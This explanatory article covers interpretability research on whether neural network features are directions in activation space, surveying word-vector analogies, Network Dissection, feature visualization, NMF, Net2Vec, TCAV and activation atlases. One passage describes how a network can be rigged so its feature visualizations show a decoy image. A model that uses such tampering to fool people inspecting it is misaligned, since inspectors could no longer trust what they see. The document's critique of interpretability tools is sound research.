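# Directions in activation space as the units of neural network representation, and where linear descriptions of features fail

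## Neurons, activation vectors and directions

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. An image classifier starts with the brightness of each pixel and ends with a score for each label, such as "banana" or "projector". A language model starts with text coded as numbers and ends with a score for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until the outputs are right. Because no one writes the rules that turn inputs into outputs, researchers who want to know how the network works have to figure it out afterwards. The field that tries to do this is called mechanistic interpretability.

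Between input and output, a neural network produces long lists of intermediate numbers, and anyone studying it has to decide how to divide those lists into meaningful pieces. A single number often goes up for unrelated inputs, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, so many researchers study fixed mixtures of the numbers instead of one number at a time. They call such a mixture a direction, a term borrowed from geometry.

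### From neurons to vectors

The basic part of a layer is the neuron. Each neuron has a number called a weight for each of its inputs, and one more number called the bias. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The standard example is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

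For example, a neuron might have two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. For the inputs 3 and 4, the total is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so ReLU outputs 1 and the neuron is "on". For the inputs 1 and 4, the total is 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so ReLU outputs 0 and the neuron is "off". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) pictures the inputs whose total is zero as a straight boundary (a line for two inputs, a plane for three) between the "on" and "off" regions. The weights determine the boundary's tilt, and the bias determines its position.

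A layer is a row of neurons that share the same inputs. Stack their weights into a table W, one row per neuron, and their biases into a list b, and the whole layer becomes one line:

x = ReLU(Wu + b)

Here u is the list of input numbers and x is the list of output numbers. The part inside the brackets, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, is an affine map. Applying two affine maps in a row is equivalent to applying a single affine map, so without ReLU or a similar nonlinear function between layers, a network with any number of layers would reduce to one affine map.

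An input's activation vector at a given layer is the ordered list of that layer's neuron outputs when the network processes the input. If the layer has two neurons, the vector has two entries, and one can plot it as a point on a plane, with the first neuron's output on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. This plane is the layer's activation space. An activation space has one axis per neuron, and real ones have far too many to draw. Language models commonly use vectors with thousands of entries. In InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of this research, Black and colleagues studied a point late in the network where the activation vector has 40,768 entries, 832 for each cell of a seven-by-seven grid laid over the image.

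### Reading along a direction

A direction is an arrow of length 1 in activation space. In two dimensions (0.6, 0.8) qualifies, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. To read an activation vector along it, multiply the matching entries and add the results. For the activation vector (3, 4) this gives

3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

The result is the projection of the vector onto the direction. Here it is 5, because (3, 4) has length 5 and points the same way as (0.6, 0.8). The projection of (3, 4) onto the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A projection discards whatever part of the vector is perpendicular to the direction, so vectors that are far apart can have the same projection. For example, (5, 0) and (1, 3) both have a projection of 3 onto (0.6, 0.8).

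A direction is a weighted mix of neurons, such as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. A single neuron is the special case (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a researcher who studies directions still considers every neuron, along with many other candidates. The network itself also uses directions, because the weighted sum inside a neuron is, up to a scaling factor, a projection onto the direction of its weights. A neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out any direction of the previous one in a single step, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes.

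### The proposal and its three claims

Suppose a network encodes various properties of its input: that an image contains a curve at a certain angle, that a text is in French. Researchers call such properties features. The proposal that this work follows from the 2010s to 2026 is that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each one stretched by the strength of its feature:

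x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + error

The dᵢ are the directions, which stay the same for every input. The aᵢ are the strengths, which change from input to input, and the error is the part not captured by the sum. In an example from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), a₁ might measure how much a text discusses cats, and d₁ would be the direction in which the model represents this.

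The proposal is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase to a 1976 psychology paper about a mental number line, and credit Elhage and colleagues with popularizing it in machine learning. They counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Some of these papers apply the formula to every feature and others only to some, so it helps to separate the three claims it contains.

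One is that features add. Let "cats" have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "French" the direction (0.8, −0.6), in a layer whose numbers may also be negative. A French text about cats, with strength 5 for cats and 2 for French, then has the activation vector

5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4.6, 2.8).

Nothing new appears because the two features occur together. The vector for the pair is the vector for cats plus the vector for French.

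Another claim is that projection recovers the strengths. Projecting (4.6, 2.8) onto the cat direction gives 2.76 + 2.24 = 5, and projecting it onto the French direction gives 3.68 − 1.68 = 2. Both readings are exact, but only because the two directions are perpendicular. If the French direction were (1, 0) instead, the activation vector would be (5, 4) and the reading along the cat direction would be 6.2, which is too high by 1.2. This excess is called interference, and some interference is unavoidable in a layer that encodes more features than it has neurons, a condition known as superposition.

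Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate these two claims, which earlier authors had often treated as one. They call the first linear representation and the second linear accessibility, and note that the vector used to read a feature need not be the direction that encodes it. In the example above with directions that are not perpendicular, multiplying (5, 4) by (0, 1.25) instead of (0.6, 0.8) gives exactly 5, because (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to the French direction, so French adds nothing to the result. This method is limited when there are many features. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer needs more neurons to make all its features readable by such sums than to store them in recoverable form.

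The formula also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning at every strength and whatever other features are present. Doubling a₁ has to mean "more about cats", never "about dogs", and d₁ has to mean cats whether or not the text is in French. Black and colleagues describe a vector's direction as carrying the meaning and its length as carrying something like intensity or certainty. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, named two of the requirements "Composition as Addition" and "Intensity as Scaling". He conceded that the 2022 definition had combined them with a separate idea, that every feature occupies just one dimension. Olah considered addition and scaling more fundamental than the one-dimension requirement, and allowed that some features might need several dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) still finds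 no consensus on the correct formulation.

The choice of unit matters for reading or changing what a network computes. If a feature is a direction, one weighted sum of activations is enough to monitor it, and adding or subtracting the direction gives what *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes as a direct handle on the model's behaviour. If the feature is not a direction, the same two operations measure and alter an unintended mixture of things.

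Reading a feature and changing it also test different things. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A representation has formed if one can decode the feature from the activation vector, and it is used if later layers rely on it to produce the output. A successful reading shows that the representation has formed, but not whether later layers use it.

### What is linear and what is not

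The word "linear" refers only to the step from features to the activation vector. Elhage and colleagues write that the features themselves are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input", rather than simple sums of pixels or letters.

A feature can lie along a direction in activation space without being a linear function of the input. For example, the input might be two pixels, p and q, each either dark (0) or bright (1), and the feature might be "exactly one of the two is bright". No weighted sum of p and q plus a bias can compute this feature. For any such sum, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but for this feature the totals are 0 and 2. Two layers can compute it. The first layer has two neurons, ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p), and a neuron in the second layer adds their outputs, giving 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they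 match. The feature therefore lies along that neuron's axis in the second layer's activation space. "Text in French" is a far more complicated function of its input, but the same reasoning applies. The earlier layers may do any amount of nonlinear computation, because the hypothesis concerns only how the result is represented.

Whether a representation is linear also depends on what counts as a feature, since it can be linear with respect to one list of features and not another. Garg and colleagues count any function that assigns a number to each input, so a feature exists independently of any model. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve the word for units of a network's representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Elhage and colleagues found the first definition too loose, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features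 in a way that "cat plus car" does not. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of its own, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

### Why the neuron axes might be special

If any direction can carry a feature, a purely linear network gives no reason to favour the few that are neurons. Two layers without ReLU compute the output W₂W₁u. If W₁ is replaced by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, the two changes cancel and every output stays the same, but the activation vectors between the layers change direction. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses the freedom that such networks leave to choose weights that solve a small classification task perfectly and whose activation vectors form the outline of an elephant when plotted.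 It makes little sense to ask what the first neuron of such a layer represents, because in an equally good network the first neuron can respond differently to the same inputs.

ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the totals (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn anticlockwise then gives (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, it gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so in general one can't insert a rotation before ReLU and undo it afterwards. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates a classical result that the only invertible linear maps that give the same answer whether applied before or after ReLU are those that reorder the neurons or multiply each by a positive number, neither of which mixes one neuron with another.

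Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture distinguishes the neuron axes from all other directions. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues speculated that this might justify the common practice of interpreting individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues were more cautious. They held that a privileged basis is necessary for interpreting individual neurons and makes features more likely to align with them, but does not guarantee that any feature will.

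*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) provides evidence that the incentive is real. Bird trained small networks to reproduce images of handwritten digits and similar pictures, with the nonlinear function acting along a chosen set of directions instead of along the neurons. In one case, the layer had 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions. After training, the activation vectors clustered around some of the chosen directions and showed no alignment with the neuron axes.

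The largest language models are transformers, which pass information from layer to layer through a running total, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. In trained models, the axes of this stream are less arbitrary than those of a linear network, which is unexpected because no ReLU acts on the stream directly. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its adjustments separately for each coordinate.

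## 2013 to 2017: from single neurons to directions in image classifiers

Neuroscientists often study a brain cell by finding which sights or sounds make it fire. Researchers did the same with neurons in image classifiers. They ran a large set of images through a trained network, chose one neuron, and looked at the few images that activated it most. If these all showed wheels, they called the neuron a wheel detector. They treated the neuron axes as the natural place to look for meaning, although they could have inspected any other direction in activation space the same way.

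In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) inspected directions other than the axes of single neurons. The paper is better known for adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to see that make a network give the wrong label, but it begins with a simpler experiment. Let φ(x) be the activation vector for an image x, and let eᵢ be the axis of neuron i. The usual method finds the images with the largest φ(x) · eᵢ, which is the activation of neuron i. Szegedy and colleagues instead found the images with the largest φ(x) · v, where v is a random direction.

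They did this for a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST and for AlexNet, a classifier of photographs from ImageNet, ranking images that the networks had not seen in training. One neuron in the digit network gave a row of mostly 0s, 5s and 6s, which they described as sharing a round stroke at the bottom. One random direction gave a row of 2s, which they described as sharing a loop at the lower left. The rows of photographs from AlexNet also seemed coherent to them, for both neurons and random directions. They concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the semantic information in a network's upper layers.

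The evidence for this is thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye and did not report how many random directions produced a coherent row. Some of their descriptions are also loose. They describe one neuron as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", which fits many digits. Random directions might also look meaningful simply because a trained classifier tends to give similar activation vectors to images of the same digit. The images furthest along almost any direction will therefore probably come from one or two digits and share some strokes.

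### Word vectors

Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that research on language had recently reached a similar but stronger conclusion. Many language models first look up each word in a table of vectors, one per word, and training adjusts these vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained such a model on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that pairs of words with the same relationship differ by roughly the same vector. The vector from "apple" to "apples" is close to the vector from "car" to "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to "queen".

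A made-up example in two dimensions shows the idea. Let "man" be (1, 1), "woman" (1, 3) and "king" (4, 2). Then

king − man + woman = (4, 2) − (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (4, 4),

and if the offset for gender is constant, "queen" is at (4, 4). The vertical direction then carries gender, whichever word one adds it to. This is the additive part of the linear representation hypothesis. As in a layer without ReLU, single coordinates have no special role here, and Szegedy and colleagues inferred that the individual entries are unlikely to mean much.

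Real word vectors fit this pattern only approximately, so the method picks the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. Mikolov and colleagues tested this method on 8,000 grammatical questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" Their best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, compared with a small fraction of a percent for random guessing.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, reached 75.0% on a different set of 19,544 questions, which also covered facts such as which country Athens is in. They built the linear structure in on purpose. Their starting point was how often words occur near each other. In their corpus, the probability of finding "solid" near "ice" was 8.9 times the probability of finding it near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085, and for "water", which goes with both, it was 1.36. They wanted differences between word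 vectors to encode such ratios, and so looked for vectors that satisfy

(ice − steam) · solid = log 8.9 ≈ 2.2,

where "solid" stands for a second vector that each word has for its role as a neighbour. The same product is about −2.5 for "gas" and 0.3 for "water". Reading along the difference between "ice" and "steam" therefore shows which of the two a word goes with. That GloVe vectors have meaningful directions is less of a surprise than it was for the model of Mikolov and colleagues, whose only training task was to predict words.

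The high score did not carry over to a broader test. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, noted that over half of the older test's semantic questions concerned a single relation, between capitals and countries. They compiled BATS, a set of 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. A GloVe model they trained scored 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on BATS. It did best on inflections such as "follow" and "followed". It scored at least 20% on only three of the ten relations that build a new word with a prefix or suffix, such as "life" and "lifeless". It also did badly on synonyms and category names ("cat" and "feline"). Gladkova and colleagues left open whether the vectors fail to encode the low-scoring relations or encode them in some form other than a constant offset. Lee and colleagues take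 the drop as evidence that whether linear representations are found depends on the model, the test data and the features.

Even the good scores overstate how much the offset contributes. The standard procedure bars the three words in the question from being the answer. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, lifted this rule and found that the nearest word to the result was the starting word in 93% of cases, as if "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave "king". With the rule back in place, some questions hardly needed the offset. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of the starting word was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. But adding the offset beat taking the nearest neighbour in every category, by an average of 33 to 42 percentage points depending on the set of vectors.

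More direct measurements also find a real but modest effect. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) measured how consistently the offsets within a relation match. Relations in the BATS dataset scored above chance, while randomly assembled ones did not, but the scores for semantic relations were low. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) proposes an explanation for this regularity. It models each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, that determine which words occur together. Linear analogies follow from the resulting co-occurrence statistics. The model also explains why the analogies persist even after every word pair with the relation in question is deleted from the training text.

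### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) was the first quantitative test, in image classifiers, of the claim that random directions are as good as neurons. Its dataset, Broden, combines several image collections and has labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels the concept covers.

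Their scoring method relies on a feature of convolutional networks, the type of image classifier used in all this work. A convolutional layer applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image, so a neuron produces a map of activations rather than a single number. (Papers call such a neuron a unit or a channel.) For each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole data set. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and marked the pixels above this level. Then they compared the marked area with the area that the labels assign to a concept, and computed

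score = shared area / combined area,

with both areas summed over the data set. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 140 and the two areas share 40, the combined area is 200 and the score is 0.2. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. This is a low bar, but they report that other thresholds did not change how the networks ranked. The score for a whole layer was the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

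They used this count to test the claim of Szegedy and colleagues. They took a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and multiplied the activation vectors of its last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, by a random rotation matrix. They then scored each of the 256 resulting perpendicular directions as if it were a neuron. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it. The number of detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If concepts appeared in most directions, the number should have stayed about the same.

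Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found the same result in a longer study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both. To check that the rotated vectors were just as useful for classification, they retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier on rotated and unrotated vectors. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated vectors and 51.9% with the unrotated ones. This suggests that the upper layers don't need concepts to align with individual neurons, even though they do align.

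Szegedy and colleagues probably saw no difference because a direction's top few images can look coherent even when the direction as a whole is not. Zhou and colleagues found an example in one of their rotated directions. Its top images looked like a convincing set of heads, but its overlap score across the whole data set was lower than that of the best head neuron.

In a space of 256 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically gives each neuron a weight of around 1/16, positive or negative, so reading along it mixes a little of every neuron. If concepts were no more likely to align with the neuron axes than with other directions, such a mixture would match them as well as a single neuron does. The 80% drop shows that they are more likely to align with the neuron axes, as one would expect if ReLU gives the layer a privileged basis. As a further hint, Zhou and colleagues found significantly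 fewer detectors in networks trained with batch normalization, a technique that rescales each neuron's activations during training. They guessed that the rescaling lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

The test compares neurons only with random directions, so a carefully chosen direction could still score higher than every neuron. Bau and colleagues wrote that a concept often lines up with a combination of several neurons. Their method also gives a low score to any neuron that detects something outside the 1,197 concepts, however consistently it does so. If a neuron matched several concepts, they kept only the best match, so a neuron that responds to two unrelated things could be counted as a detector of just one.

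### Feature visualization

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found neurons of this kind in InceptionV1. Their method creates an image instead of searching for one. It runs random noise through the network and calculates, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the chosen neuron's activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly according to the result. Olah and colleagues repeated this for 2,560 steps. The same method can visualize a direction in activation space if it maximizes the projection onto that direction instead of one neuron's activation.

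Without further constraints, the result is usually a noisy pattern that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in particular. Olah and colleagues therefore randomly shifted the image by a few pixels, resized it slightly and rotated it by up to five degrees before each step. This suppresses fine noise but preserves larger shapes. Synthetic images have an advantage over photographs because they can separate what drives a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on grass, one can't tell whether it responds to the dogs or the grass.

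A single image may show only one of several things that activate a neuron, so Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. For neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. No ordinary concept covers all three but excludes most other things. Olah and colleagues took such neurons as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. Researchers now call these neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation, superposition, came five years later.

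They then looked at directions as a more general unit, and their experience fell between the two earlier results. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did. They gave no figures for this and picked their examples by hand. When they added a neuron for "black and white" to a neuron for "mosaic", the visualization of the resulting direction was a black-and-white mosaic, which reminded them of the sums with word vectors.

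### How far to trust the pictures

Feature visualization has drawn criticism from the start. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, argued that the constraints that make the images look natural are themselves an interpretation, made before anyone looks at the result. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that one can make the images show almost anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that is 99.49% accurate at distinguishing photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimization. Its output controls two gates made of ReLU neurons, one of which passes on the original neuron's signal when the input is a photograph, while the other passes on a decoy's signal when the input is synthetic. The researchers can set the decoy's weights as they like. With this circuit, the visualization of a neuron could be the Mona Lisa,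 while the network's accuracy on photographs only fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This matters most for someone inspecting a network that another party trained and may have tampered with. But Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in the ordinary InceptionV1. They made visualizations for the final outputs, such as "crocodile", and compared the activations these produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, the crocodile visualization resembled crocodile photographs about as little as photographs of flowers or pizza do, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore seems to process synthetic images quite differently from natural ones in most of its layers.

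Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on feature visualization. Knowing which image activates a neuron most puts hardly any constraint on how the neuron responds to other images. For any neuron, there is another possible neuron with the same most and least activating images but very different responses to other inputs. So even someone who has both images, and knows that they come from a neural network, has no guarantee of predicting whether a new image will activate the neuron strongly or weakly. The proof rules out guarantees, but a visualization can still suggest a hypothesis to check against photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues did not conclude that the method should be abandoned.

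This problem leaves the main findings of 2017 mostly unaffected. The rotation test used labelled photographs and no synthetic images. For the cat-and-car neuron, Olah and colleagues showed photographs from the data set next to the visualizations, and nobody had manipulated the network. The evidence for the black-and-white mosaic is weaker because it is a synthetic image.

Geirhos and colleagues also raise an objection from neuroscience, where the habit of studying single neurons began, and it applies to Network Dissection as well. In 1988 Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to work out the shape of surfaces from their shading. Some of its neurons looked like edge detectors when judged by their inputs, and only their outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a surface was convex or concave. Knowing what activates a neuron or a direction is therefore not enough to establish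 what the network uses it for.

By the end of 2017, the evidence favoured neurons over random directions, but some neurons clearly mixed several features. If better directions existed, researchers needed a way to find them among infinitely many candidates. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether any directions were particularly meaningful. Within a year, researchers were using matrix factorization to derive directions from the activations themselves, and sets of example images to derive concept vectors.

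## 2018 to 2021: building blocks, concept vectors and circuits in vision models

By 2018, researchers had two ways to find a meaningful direction without trying random ones. They could run an algorithm on a layer's activations to find which neurons tend to be active together, or they could choose a concept such as "striped", collect images of it, and train a simple classifier to detect it from the activations. A group around Chris Olah also used a slower method, tracing the connections of individual neurons in InceptionV1 until they could rebuild a small part of the network by hand.

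### The cube of activations

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) designed interfaces that show what InceptionV1 detects in an image. For one image, a convolutional layer produces a three-dimensional block of numbers, which they call a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, or neuron. A slice at one position is an activation vector, and a slice for one channel is a map of where that channel is active.

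"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) introduced the "semantic dictionary" to make activations readable. It uses feature visualization to pair each channel with a synthetic image of what activates it most, and sorts the channels by how active they are. At a position on a Labrador's head, the top of the list might show a floppy ear, a dog's snout and some fur. The dictionary uses pictures because verbal labels lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears they respond to most.

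The dictionary shows what a layer detects, but not how much each detection matters for the final answer. For that they used attribution, which multiplies an activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output rises as the activation rises:

attribution = activation × gradient

If the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 and the Labrador score rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the channel's attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The attribution of a group of channels is the sum of their individual attributions.

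This method treats the rest of the network as linear, although it is nonlinear. Suppose the score is ReLU(a − 3) and the activation a is 4. The gradient is 1, so the attribution is 4, but setting the activation to 0 would only lower the score from 1 to 0. The researchers acknowledged that many attribution methods are unreliable. They trusted theirs most between neighbouring layers, where the mapping is close to linear.

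### Grouping neurons with matrix factorization

One cube of activations can hold tens of thousands of numbers, too many to inspect, so "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" groups them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). The first step is to flatten the cube into a table with one row per position and one column per channel. NMF then approximates the table using a few patterns of channels and the strength of each pattern at each position, with no negative numbers in either.

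For example, a tiny layer might have four positions and three channels:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fine texture | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Two patterns, "dog" (2, 1, 0) and "grass" (0, 1, 3), reproduce this table exactly. Position 1 is twice the dog pattern, position 2 is the dog pattern, position 3 is the grass pattern, and position 4 is the sum of the two. The fine-texture channel belongs to both patterns because fur and grass both have fine texture. On real data, the algorithm starts with a guess and adjusts the patterns and their strengths to reduce the squared error, but some error always remains.

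Without the ban on negative numbers, the patterns (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −3) would work equally well, since half their sum is the dog pattern and half their difference is the grass pattern. Infinitely many other pairs would work too. With the ban, NMF has only one exact solution with two patterns for this table, the dog and grass patterns, apart from rescaling. The ban also suits layers that end in ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that groups found this way seemed more independent and more meaningful than groups found without the ban, though this was the researchers' impression and they gave no measurements.

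With six groups, the method reduces the cube for the late layer that Black and colleagues studied from 40,768 numbers to 5,286, made up of 6 × 49 strengths and 6 × 832 channel weights.

Rescaling each pattern to length 1 gives a direction, which for the dog pattern is roughly (0.89, 0.45, 0). Later papers cite the article as evidence that features are directions, but it supports this only weakly. A feature's direction has to stay the same for every input, and each of these groups came from a single image and reflects which channels were active together in it. If another photograph showed the dog only at positions that also contained grass, every row might be a multiple of (2, 2, 3), and NMF would return a single dog-and-grass pattern. The researchers wrote that reusing a grouping on another image would not be effective and that each image needs its own.

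This limit comes from the choice of table rather than from NMF. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) put the activations for many butterfly photographs into one table and could use the resulting groups of neurons to find butterflies in other images. But *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* did not test whether its directions hold across images. It cited earlier research, such as the "king" and "queen" arithmetic, as evidence that directions can be meaningful. It cited then-recent work by others, including Net2Vec and concept activation vectors, for "globally" meaningful directions.

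### Net2Vec

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued that a layer must represent at least some concepts with combinations of channels, because it usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene. To find these combinations, they learned one weight per channel for each labelled concept in Broden, the dataset built for Network Dissection, mainly using AlexNet.

One of Fong and Vedaldi's two tasks was to mark the pixels that a concept covers. They took each channel's threshold from Network Dissection and replaced activations above it with 1 and the rest with 0. At each position, they multiplied these values by learned weights and added up the results. If the sum was above zero, the position counted as part of the concept. For example, if three channels have weights of 1.5, 1 and −3 for "grass", a position where only the first two are set to 1 has a sum of 2.5 and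 counts as grass. If the third is also set to 1, the sum is −0.5 and the position doesn't count. Training adjusted the weights to match the labelled pixels, and Fong and Vedaldi measured the overlap between predicted and labelled pixels on separate images.

The other task was to tell whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. For this, they averaged each channel's activations over the image and learned a weighted sum of the averages, plus a bias.

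On both tasks, the learned combinations beat the best single channel on average, and for some colours they were up to four times as good. To see how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and retrained those weights. On the pixel task, accuracy peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. On the other task, accuracy levelled off by 50 channels for most categories, and at around 15 for scenes. They concluded that most concepts need several channels, and that one channel often helps to encode several concepts.

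Directions chosen for a concept match it better than single neurons do, a point that the rotation test of Bau and colleagues left open. Part of this advantage follows from the method, because a single channel is a combination in which all other weights are zero. Learned weights can do worse than a single channel only by overfitting the training images, which may be why accuracy fell for materials and parts once more than 8 channels were available.

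The pixel task is also not quite a test of the linear representation hypothesis. Its weights apply to ones and zeros, so they define a direction in a space of binary values, and a channel barely above its threshold counts as much as one far above it. The task with averaged activations is closer to reading along a direction in activation space. Both tasks assume that a single set of weights fits a concept in every image. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares global vectors of this kind with local ones to study how a concept's representation varies.

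### Concept activation vectors

Net2Vec can show that a layer contains information about stripes, but not that the network uses it to recognize zebras. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a test for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors).

The user collects images of a concept, such as striped patterns, and a set of random images. After computing an activation vector for each image at some layer, the user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, known as its normal, is the concept activation vector v, which points towards the striped images. For a photograph of a zebra, one then calculates how fast the zebra score rises as the activation vector moves along v:

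sensitivity = gradient · v

If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so moving the activation slightly in the "striped" direction slightly increases the model's "zebra" output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the sensitivity is positive.

A linear classifier produces a normal vector even when both sets of images are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time. They kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5, the score they expected from a meaningless direction.

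They also tested the method on networks for which they could estimate how much each concept mattered. They trained networks on photographs with the class name written into the image as a caption, and in some training sets many of the captions were wrong. They then measured accuracy on photographs without captions, which was low for networks that had relied on them. TCAV scores for "caption" and "object" closely followed these results. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that matter most. People who looked at these maps for the same networks picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

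A classifier's normal is the best direction for telling two sets of images apart, but the network can encode the concept in a different direction. Suppose a layer encodes stripes along (1, 0) and grass along (0.6, 0.8), and the amount of grass varies a lot in both sets of images. A good classifier for stripes should ignore grass, so its normal has to be perpendicular to the grass direction. The normal is therefore (0.8, −0.6), about 37 degrees away from the stripe direction. Garg and colleagues later drew this distinction between the vector used to read a feature and the direction that encodes it.

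The difference can produce a false result. Moving one unit along (0.8, −0.6) adds 1.25 units of stripes and removes 0.75 units of grass. If the output falls with grass and does not depend on stripes, its sensitivity along this vector is still positive for every image, and the TCAV score for stripes is 100%. Repeating the test with new random images doesn't help, because the normal is about the same each time. The opposite problem occurs if all the striped images were taken outdoors, because the classifier may then partly detect "outdoors".

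The score also counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so a concept that barely affects the output can score as high as one that dominates it. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict the effect of adding or removing the whole concept. Still, TCAV tested a direction by its effect on the output, which Network Dissection and Net2Vec did not do, and it used the same direction for every image.

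### Activation atlases

Net2Vec and TCAV both require someone to think of a concept first. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) avoids this by mapping the activation vectors that occur in InceptionV1. The researchers passed one million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the activation vector at one random position in each. They used an algorithm called UMAP to arrange these vectors on a flat map so that similar ones tend to be close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used feature visualization to make a picture of each average.

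In a middle layer, one corner of the map shows animal heads, followed by fur, legs, bare ground and finally water. The map helped the researchers predict that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale would make the network answer "great white shark", and understand why.

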